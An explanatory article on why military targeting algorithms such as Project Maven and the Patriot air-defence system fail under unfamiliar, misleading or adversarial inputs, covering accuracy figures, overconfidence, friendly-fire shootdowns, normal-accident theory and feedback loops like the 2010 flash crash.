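# Brittleness of military algorithms under adversarial or misleading inputs

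## What does it mean for a military algorithm to be brittle?

Armed forces use software to find possible targets in images and other sensor data, label them, rank them by importance and, in some weapons, attack them. Such software is brittle if it works well in the conditions its makers prepared it for but fails sharply, often without warning, in others. Brittleness is especially worrying in war because combat conditions seldom match those of a test range, and because each side gains when the other's software fails.

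Much of the public evidence comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, which American forces now use to plan and order strikes, grew out of that project. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives a Pentagon official's count of its users.

### From sensor to attack

Soldiers call the path from a sensor to an attack the kill chain. The US Air Force divides it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, or F2T2EA (Noema, *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*). In plainer terms, a person or machine detects an object, classifies it, tracks it, ranks it against other targets, approves an attack and strikes. Software now does some of the work at every step, though in most systems a person still approves the attack.

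For detection, computer-vision models search live satellite or drone video and draw a yellow box on the operator's screen around each possible target, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Classification identifies the object in the box. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026, told The Wire China that Maven's developers recently showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Tracking means following one object from frame to frame, and the same developers want small uncrewed boats to track ships this way. Maven's first algorithms in Somalia instead judged each video frame separately, so the boxes flickered on and off and the analysts soon stopped using the algorithms, Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the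 Age of AI Warfare*.

Military Times reported that in the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the Maven Smart System used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by strategic importance. A separate algorithm in Maven ranks the aircraft and weapons that could carry out a given strike. American forces used Maven to help them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS estimates is ten times as many as they could have hit before they had the system.

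Armed forces say they leave approval to people, but here the software presents the case and the operator approves it with a click. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, repeats one officer's account of how fast the clicks can come: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The operator can order the strike from the same screen, and some of Maven's algorithms are now built into weapons. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, describes Goalkeeper, a loitering munition (a drone that waits in the air for a target, then crashes into it), and Whiplash, a jet ski full of explosives. Either could find and attack targets on its own.

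### Rules, learned models and the human part

Older weapons follow rules that an engineer wrote down. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s, homes in on radar signals, and anyone with the design can work out what it will do. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) treats the Harpy as predictable because its tracking function is simple.

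A learned model has no such list of rules. Its developers collect images, have people label what each one shows, and run a training program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images. The labels are also a weak point. Maven first relied on military volunteers, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives over the pictures, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which oversees part of the project, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, according to The Wire China.

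A model trained to recognise tanks learns whatever pattern separates the labelled tanks from everything else in its training images, without being given features such as tracks and a turret. If every tank in those images stands on sand, the colour of the sand may separate them as well as the shape of the hull does. The developers won't detect this if they test only on more pictures of the same desert.

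Hand-written software can be brittle too. Manson's book describes an American device for calling in strikes that ran out of battery in Afghanistan in 2001. When it came back on, its coordinates had reset to its own position, and the missile hit the Americans using it. An engineer checking the design for that fault could have found it, whereas inspection seldom reveals a learned model's faults because they are spread across its internal numbers.

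A weapon's degree of autonomy is separate from how its software was developed. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The American definition is similar, and critics object that it includes naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The Harpy counts as autonomous even though its software was not developed through machine learning. The Maven Smart System relies heavily on machine learning, but it is a decision-support system that gathers and ranks information for people, who formally make the decisions.

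The line between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest. American officials often promise a "human in the loop", but, as Manson pointed out to Hendrix, the Pentagon's written policy requires only appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. From her reporting in 2023 and 2024, she counted six points in one decision cycle where people had worked. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of those points, and people were becoming supervisors at another.

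### Three ways to leave the training data behind

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, wrote in 2020 that an algorithm is brittle when it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that performance often declines rapidly, and that variations a person would think irrelevant can cause the decline.

The most common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it processes in use. Maven's early video came largely from the Middle East. When American forces used the algorithms in the Philippines, the objects were different, the background was green, and accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine, the algorithms could not handle snow or tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

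A test score is an average over the test's own data, so a model's accuracy can fall unexpectedly when it is used in a different mix of conditions. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time in desert and 30% in jungle, and 90% of the test images show desert. Its score is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%. A unit in the jungle would get 30% accuracy, but could not work that out from the overall score alone.

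A second cause of brittleness is misleading input that nobody designed. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of an infrared sensor that picks up the heat of several radiators close together, which the software then reports as people. Headlights reflecting in fog could have a similar effect, and on the uncrewed boats a drop of sea spray on a single lens can break the tracking. A statistician might fairly call all of these distribution shift, but they are harder to prepare for than a known change of environment. Developers who know that a force is going to the jungle can collect pictures of jungle, but they can't anticipate every odd coincidence.

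Adversarial inputs are designed to make a system give a wrong output. In civilian experiments, researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign and got a Tesla in self-driving mode to accelerate to 85, and a paper label that read "iPod" led an object-recognition program to identify an apple as an iPod. A more refined method is the adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern computed to fool a particular model. An enemy, unlike bad weather, looks for a model's weakest point, so average accuracy is a poor guide to how a system will perform under attack.

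*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), is the fullest early treatment of the first two causes. It argues that autonomous systems need data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data their developers used. Battlefields will not reliably supply such data because they are harsh, changeable and full of people trying to deceive. The report concludes that some failures are therefore certain, but nobody can predict which. If tests show that a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can watch for that error, but if no test included a row of radiators, they have no reason to doubt the system's output until after the shooting.

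When the report came out, Holland Michel called the failures of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" in a UNIDIR press release. "Unforeseeable" is too strong for some of the cases above. Anyone who knew where Maven's footage came from could have guessed that jungle and snow would cause trouble. But it was much harder to guess how far accuracy would drop, which a commander needs to know.

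### Wrong targets, missed targets and misplaced confidence

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish false positives, where the software reports a target that isn't there, from false negatives, where it misses one that is. Detectors usually score each possible object and report those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the software find more real targets but also report more false ones, and raising it reduces both.

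Long after Maven went into use in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, it would produce 1,000 false detections across 100 square kilometres. If the area held 50 real vehicles and the software found them all, fewer than one detection in twenty would mark a real vehicle. False negatives are also a problem. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are under camouflage.

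Whether a false detection or a miss does more harm depends on what the software is looking for. A false detection of a tank in open water wastes a munition, and in a city it may lead to civilian deaths. When the software is looking for civilians, a miss is more dangerous, and software can do better than people at spotting them. As American forces were about to launch one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. In a later test on the same video, Maven detected him in less than one second.

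Most models also attach a confidence to each answer. In a common design, the model computes a raw score for every category it has learned and rescales the scores to add up to one; the largest is the confidence. This number is easily mistaken for accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right. The two agree only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. Developers can check calibration on test data, but the result holds only for similar data. An image unlike anything in training still gets scores that add up to one, and their sum doesn't measure how unfamiliar the image is.

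### The Air Force test

The standard example of this gap is a test of an experimental Air Force target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports how Major General Daniel Simpson, then the service's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described the recent test in 2021. The program performed well on slanting views of one surface-to-surface missile, all from the same sensor. When testers switched it to a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25% of the time.

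The 90% figure was the program's own confidence, although retellings sometimes treat it as accuracy that fell to 25%. Simpson gave no measured accuracy for the easier condition. "It was confidently wrong," he said, and this worried him more than the low accuracy. Suppose operators must review every detection below 80% confidence and may accept the rest without review. A program that was right a quarter of the time and reported 25% confidence would be a nuisance, because they would have to review everything. The program Simpson described could have led them to accept three wrong detections without review for every right one.

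The test is limited evidence because the account of it is one official's spoken summary, without a sample size. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so the summary does not show which change made the algorithm perform worse. But Simpson wanted the Air Force to continue with target-recognition AI, and he had no obvious motive to exaggerate its failures.

Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. This convincingly explains the 25% accuracy, and Cummings similarly told Defense One that armed forces often have many images of one kind and very few of any other. Pictures of pedestrians, for example, are easier to get than pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle. Developers fill some of the gap with synthetic images generated from real ones. Simpson's explanation accounts less well for the program's 90% confidence. Better data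 would have made the program right more often on overhead views, but it could still have been just as overconfident on the next unfamiliar view.

If a model's confidence does not reveal its errors, someone has to keep checking its answers against the truth after it enters service, which is far from assured. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets, and officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use.

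### How accurate is Maven?

The most quoted figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. That last figure can't fairly be compared with the 84%, because fog hampers people too and there is no accompanying score for analysts in the same conditions. The 84% should also be treated with some caution, since Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team struggled to say whether its algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no human baseline.

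Earlier accuracy figures for Project Maven conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a claim of about 80% accuracy one week into the first combat trials, but according to Kraus, more than half of Maven's detections in Somalia were incorrect. Both could be true if the first figure is the share of real objects that the software labelled correctly and the second is the share of its detections that marked nothing of interest. It is impossible to tell without knowing how each figure was defined.

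Manson's book gives the newest numbers, though they come from older events. Success rates fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, and recovered only after the Americans gathered satellite images of Russian tanks and had the vendors retrain the algorithms. This took time, which a force may not have in the first days of a war.

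No newer comparison with human analysts seems to be public. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* mentions "high accuracy" but gives no figure. The Pentagon began a large collection effort on Chinese ships in 2023, but Manson says that accuracy in identifying them is still "not where anyone would want it to be". Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, studied results on the ground and found no evidence that Maven's introduction had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Strikes also depend on weapons, orders and people, so this finding cannot establish how well the software identifies objects, but it counts against the assumption that faster detection by itself protects civilians.

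Maven's published scores cover only detection and classification. They don't cover ranking or the records that planners use alongside the imagery. Those records were reportedly years out of date for the school that an American missile hit in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

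## Why is it hard to predict how the parts of a complex weapon system will interact?

An accuracy score measures one part of a weapon system. In use, a detector passes its results to tracking software, a display, a person and a launcher, while radios and neighbouring units supply other information. The system can fail even if every part meets its specification.

Suppose a radar must report each new aircraft within one second, an identification system must answer a query within three seconds, and a launcher in automatic mode must fire within two seconds at anything not yet identified as friendly. Each part can pass its own test, but together they can fire at a friendly aircraft a second before the identification arrives. Nobody would find this fault by inspecting the parts one at a time, because it is in the timing between them.

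Engineers call behaviour emergent when it arises from interactions between parts and they can't easily predict it from the parts alone. Such behaviour can be useful. In the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, Daniel Trusilo gives the example of an ant colony, where thousands of ants together dig complex structures underground. He also suggests, without evidence from a trial, that each drone's path in a swarm may become harder to predict while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable.

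### Forty conditions, a trillion combinations

Testers can look for bad interactions by running the parts together, but the number of combinations grows fast. Each condition with two states, such as a radio link that is up or down, or identification codes that a crew has loaded or forgotten, doubles the total. Forty such conditions give 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about 35 years. With fifty conditions, it would take more than 35,000 years.

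Scharre, who had helped set the Pentagon's policy on autonomous systems, explains in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) why complexity makes weapons risky. He quotes the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist, which said there are "simply too many possible states" to test each one.

Most of the trillion combinations are harmless, and random testing can find a fault in far less than 35 years if the fault depends on only a few settings. A fault that needs ten particular settings at once appears in one combination out of 1,024, so random testing at the same speed would find it in about a second on average. A fault that needs twenty would take about 17 minutes, and one that needs thirty would take 12 days. Only a fault that needs nearly all forty would take years to find.

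Engineers can also choose their tests so that just fourteen cover all four on-off combinations of every pair of conditions. They give each condition a different six-digit binary number and run six tests, one per digit, switching on the conditions that have a 1 in that place. They repeat the six with on and off reversed, then run one test with everything on and one with everything off. Any two conditions' numbers differ in at least one digit, so the test for that digit switches on only one of them, and the reversed test switches on only the other.

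This works only for conditions somebody has put on the list. In February 2007, American F-22 fighters on their first overseas deployment flew west from Hawaii towards Japan and lost much of their navigation as they crossed the International Date Line. According to Time, the aircraft carried 1.7 million lines of code, none of which handled the crossing. Several pilots tried to reboot without success, the Honolulu Advertiser reported, and the jets followed their refuelling tankers back. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, had a software patch ready within 48 hours.

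Scharre describes the incident as a total computer failure on eight aircraft. His version comes from a retired general's remarks on CNN, reprinted in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*. FlightGlobal counted twelve aircraft, and the Air Force's own account, Johnson's *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (2007), mentions only a software issue that affected navigation. The milder version is better supported, but even that failure was serious. It needed only one condition, and a single realistic simulated flight across the date line would probably have revealed it.

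### What learned models and people add

Hand-written software contains more errors than anyone can remove. Scharre gives an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at those lower rates, a program of 1.7 million lines would contain between 170 and 850 errors, though most would do no harm. NASA removed roughly all the errors from the space shuttle's code, but that took teams of engineers, and the code was only about 500,000 lines long, compared with more than 20 million for the F-35 fighter.

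Hand-written software has a specification that describes what each part should do. The developers of a learned model specify its training data and the score it must reach, but no document lists what it will report for every possible image, so an engineer who designs the next part doesn't know what that part will receive. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune in which image-recognition networks labelled what looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. A tracking program that discards every detection below 90% confidence would have kept these detections, even though both programs were working as designed. Newer networks might not mislabel the same images.

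Retraining an algorithm makes it harder to predict how it will interact with the rest of a weapon system. When vendors retrained Maven's algorithms on Russian tanks, the improved detector was in effect a new part, so results from earlier tests of the whole system no longer fully applied.

Operators add states too, because they can be wrong about what the machine is doing. A switch with two positions has four possible states if we count whether the operator knows which position it is in. In 2009, the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 froze over the Atlantic and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They noticed within 11 seconds that they had lost the airspeed readings, while the aircraft was still flying normally. They then misread its behaviour, stalled it and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre puts part of the blame on poor displays and on automation whose workings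 the pilots could not see.

In war the surroundings also include an enemy, whose own systems react to what a weapon does.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow attributed such failures to two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. He called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see, and tightly coupled if the links between parts are so fast or rigid that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. People can often manage a complex system if they have time to work out what is wrong, and they can guard a tightly coupled one if its faults follow a sequence they know. Perrow argued that accidents are "normal" in systems with both properties, meaning that they result from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

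Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. A relief valve then opened to release pressure but stuck open, and its indicator light failed as well. All this took 13 seconds. The operators faced about 2,000 alarms and took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the open one. He wrote that the essence of such an accident is the "interaction of multiple failures that are not in a direct operational sequence".

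The weakest part of the theory is its claim that accidents are inevitable. Any accident with a fixed chance of happening on each use will almost certainly happen if people use the system often enough, whether the system is simple or complex. A commander needs to know whether to expect an accident every month or every century, and Scharre concedes that designers often can't estimate the rate. Perrow's account is more useful as a warning about safeguards, because each one adds a part that can interact with the rest of the system.

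### A Tornado over Kuwait

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar and a computer to classify objects in the sky and launchers to fire missiles at them. A person must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. He thinks Safeguard's logic suited its own mission but is too brittle for Patriot, which operates at lower altitudes, in a crowded sky where mistakes are much easier to make.

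The first shooting took place early on 23 March, local time, as a British Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered many models from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's descent met those criteria.

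The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder should still have identified it as friendly by answering a coded radio query. Ground crew had checked the encrypted IFF before the flight, but it did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The coalition also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and had a poor picture of the airspace.

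The operators saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. If the operators had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed procedures and fired in what they took to be self-defence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

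Scharre counts three independent failures: the computer's classification, the IFF and the human check. The British findings suggest that they were closely linked. The lack of an IFF reply was one of the reasons the computer classified the Tornado as a missile, and the crew then relied on that classification. Three independent checks that each fail once in 100 times will all fail together once in a million times. If the first failure always causes the other two, all three will fail together once in 100 times.

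### A missile that did not exist

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave the commanders a chance to check the target again.

On 2 April, a Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery during the war, says in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that the screens showed other missiles that weren't there and labelled some American aircraft as missiles.

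The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare for a shot and gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. In Hawley's account, the Patriot missile turned on its seeker as it neared the supposed target, found no ballistic missile and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The missile killed the pilot, Nathan White.

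Scharre says only that the last step may have happened this way, and an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), says that the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile.

Because of the standby safeguard, an ordinary order to make the launchers ready amounted to an order to fire when the computers were on automatic. Once the false track appeared, the automatic mode, the launcher and the standby rule all worked as their designers intended. The F/A-18 shootdown is therefore a better example of Perrow's theory than the Tornado shootdown, in which a transponder had broken and a battery lacked its identification codes.

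Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military investigation attributed the shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this recommendation relied on hindsight. The director may well have made a mistake, but punishing him would not have changed what "ready" meant to the next tactical director.

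The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the invasion and, luckily, Hawley notes, no more missiles came. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission, so the rule prevented further accidents largely by keeping the Patriots out of use.

### Had anyone seen it coming?

Hawley's own evidence shows that people had foreseen much of what went wrong in both shootings, though he calls them normal accidents. Prewar tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not include the warnings. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes a 2003 briefing in which the Army admitted that after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles,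 operators had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly aircraft. The encrypted IFF had performed badly in many exercises. Hawley wrote a 1992 paper about the dangers of automating air defence, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

People had predicted the kinds of failure involved, though not the order in which they would combine or when, so it is too strong to say that nobody can predict such accidents. The Army didn't need to know the order to load the codes or teach crews that the computer makes mistakes.

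It has since done some of this. Trainees now learn to question the computer's classifications, and their courses include situations like those of 2003. Even so, Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

### Rare errors and millions of chances

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Army investigators called the resulting 18% error rate unacceptable. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* instead reports three attacks on friendly targets in 12 uses. Three friendly-fire incidents involved Patriots, but in one of them an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery.

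The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the number of errors with the number of chances to make them. The coalition had about 60 Patriot batteries and flew 41,000 sorties. If every battery could have observed every flight, there would have been 60 × 41,000, or about 2.5 million, chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. Two mistakes would then be an error rate of less than one in a million. The true rate was higher because no battery could see every flight, but the Board is still right that even very unlikely errors can kill people when there are so many chances to make them.

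Both figures are correct, but they measure different risks. When a Patriot fired, there was an 18% chance that its target was friendly. A pilot would care more about the chance of being shot down on a given sortie, which was about one in 20,000. The figures differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. With the same nine missiles to shoot at, keeping mistakes to 1% of engagements would have required an error rate of no more than about one in 450,000 sorties, about 22 times lower than Patriot's actual rate.

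The same software would have looked much safer in the war the Army had prepared for. Against hundreds of missiles, with few friendly aircraft nearby, two mistakes would hardly have changed the error rate. The Board therefore described Patriot's largely automatic operation as suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to Iraq, and it recommended more human control. Two events also give only a rough estimate of the rate. If the true average was two such shootings per war, chance alone could easily have produced none, or four.

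### Can a careful organisation prevent such accidents?

The best-known reply to Perrow comes from research on high-reliability organisations. Hawley summarises the work of Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who found that some organisations operate complex and dangerous technology reliably in unpredictable conditions. Their examples include air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. People in these organisations stay wary when things are going well, pay attention to small anomalies and catch errors before they grow. If this is right, accidents depend on how people run a system as well as how engineers built it.

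Two of the three examples are military, so armed forces can work this way. Hawley thinks the Army's Patriot units did not, either in 2003 or when he wrote in 2017. The units moved people to other jobs before they became experts and trained them in rote drills, which left the crews brittle in much the same way as the software. An army can change both practices if it is willing to pay for longer training and keep crews together.

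War makes other conditions harder to meet. A flight-deck crew launches and recovers aircraft day after day and can see at once when something has gone wrong. With 11 engagements among some 60 batteries, most Patriot crews never fired, so they had little chance to learn from experience. A crew with a minute to decide also has little time to look into an anomaly. Holding fire would have saved the Tornado's crew, but if the aircraft had been a missile, the Patriot crew might have died. Scharre points out that everyone around a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, whereas an enemy is trying to make a weapon fail.

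These conditions failed on 22 December 2024, when the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The cruiser had mistaken the jet, which was coming in to land on the carrier, for an anti-ship missile like those that Yemen's Houthi forces were firing. Both of the jet's crew ejected and survived. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

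The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists a chain of faults much like the Tornado's. The cruiser's IFF was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know it. The data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions had repeatedly dropped out. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. Sailors on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

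A carrier's flight deck may be a model of reliability, but this cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. It had been away during the fighting with the Houthis and had taken no part in planning the previous day's strikes on them, and the Houthis struck back earlier than its crew expected. The investigators blamed the captain's decision and concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting. That supports the high-reliability researchers, since a crew that knew its IFF was down might have held its fire. But the habits of a high-reliability organisation come from long practice together, and in war, units repeatedly have to work together without it.

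### Unpredictable, or safe up to an unknown limit?

Scharre thinks "unpredictable" is too simple a description of complex autonomous systems, because they may behave predictably and safely in most conditions. Nobody can verify their behaviour in all conditions, however, so operators don't know where the safe ones end. A die is unpredictable within known limits, because it always shows a number from one to six. Patriot was closer to the opposite. It let nearly all of the 41,000 sorties pass, but no one could say which combination of flight path, missing codes and interference would make it fire at a friendly aircraft. Trusilo's swarm is more like the die, because a commander could not say where each drone would fly but might still rely on the result.

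A system with unverified limits is in one way more dangerous than an erratic one. Crews soon stop trusting a machine that behaves oddly every day, but after years of normal operation they trust a system without knowing where it will fail. Hawley says Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made the Army complacent about the automatic mode, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

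Commanders who can't verify a weapon's limits can still restrict how much harm it could do before someone stops it. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile, which a pilot fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes, while the Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same targeting software fault, the Harpy would have far more time and space to find a wrong target, though it could hit only one target. A drone with several missiles could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles.

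Using many copies of a weapon adds to the possible harm because the copies share any software flaws and can all make the same error at once, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. In what engineers call a common-mode failure, one cause disables several supposedly independent parts, as when the 2011 tsunami knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. After the Gettysburg shooting, the Navy found that the software fault affecting the cruiser's IFF was not confined to cruisers, and a Navy officer told reporters that it was "across the board".

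## What happens when opposing sides' algorithms meet?

American engineers could have tested Patriot against a British Tornado before the invasion of Iraq because the two countries were allies, but they can't run such tests with an enemy's weapons. Each side hides its code, so testers have to guess how the other side's software will respond, and that software may change the night before a battle. Each side also searches for weaknesses, and an enemy who finds an input that makes a drone attack the wrong thing will use it again. Scharre lists enemy manipulation, along with hacking, software errors and surprises in the environment, among the causes that could make large numbers of autonomous weapons attack their own side.

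### Two cautious rules and a flock of birds

Suppose two countries, A and B, watch the same strait with drones, and each programs its software to keep 20% more drones there than the other side has. Neither rule orders an attack, and each makes sense alone, since no commander wants fewer drones than the enemy. While the strait is empty, nothing happens. Then A's radar reports a flock of birds as ten drones. A sends 12 drones, B responds with about 14, A increases its total to 17, and B increases its total to 21. If B also allows its drones to fire once more than 50 of A's come within range, they fire at the ninth step, when A's total passes 50.

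Such a loop grows if the product of the two countries' multipliers is above one and dies out if it is below one. Here each exchange multiplies the numbers by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If B aimed for only 80% of A's strength, the product would be 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the numbers would slowly shrink. But A's engineers know only their own multiplier. If they assume that B's is 0.8, their rule will look safe in every simulation they run.

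The loop's speed also matters. If officers take 50 minutes to approve each step and the drones take ten minutes to arrive, B fires after nine hours, and somebody has probably noticed the birds by then. With automatic approval, B fires after 90 minutes. Automation makes this loop only six times faster because it can't shorten the flight. A loop of radio jamming and cyberattacks could run much faster because nothing has to travel to the strait.

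### The crash of 6 May 2010

A real loop of this kind formed in the American financial markets on 6 May 2010. Staff of the CFTC and the SEC, which regulate futures and shares, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The loop began with the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

At 2:32 p.m., with prices already falling on fears about European debt, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that also reprints the official summary. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so its sales would rise with volume. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one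 minute, its target for the next would be 1,800. The program finished in 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly, probably bought the first batch. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts between them, and once they had about 3,300 they began to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, but traded nearly 140,000 contracts in the process. The fund's program responded to the extra volume by selling faster, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) describes this as positive feedback, because selling raised the volume and higher volume led to more selling.

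Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but their net purchases came to only about 200. A program that measured only volume could not distinguish this from a healthy market, even though outstanding offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Some sellers held back, more buyers appeared, and when trading resumed the price steadied and then rose. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 without causing another collapse, so its rule was dangerous only in combination with what other traders were doing.

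Individual shares took longer to recover. When prices fell sharply, many trading firms' systems triggered their own automatic pauses. Staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong or something terrible had happened, and a significant number of firms withdrew from the market. With few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and the exchanges and their industry regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40.

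The causes remain disputed. *The Flash Crash*, slides based on detailed trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, because they traded as they had on the three previous days. Mother Jones (2010) quoted a newspaper's summary that the official report had found no market manipulation. But in 2015, American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which in a market means placing orders to mislead other traders. If they were right, he deliberately fed misleading input to the algorithms.

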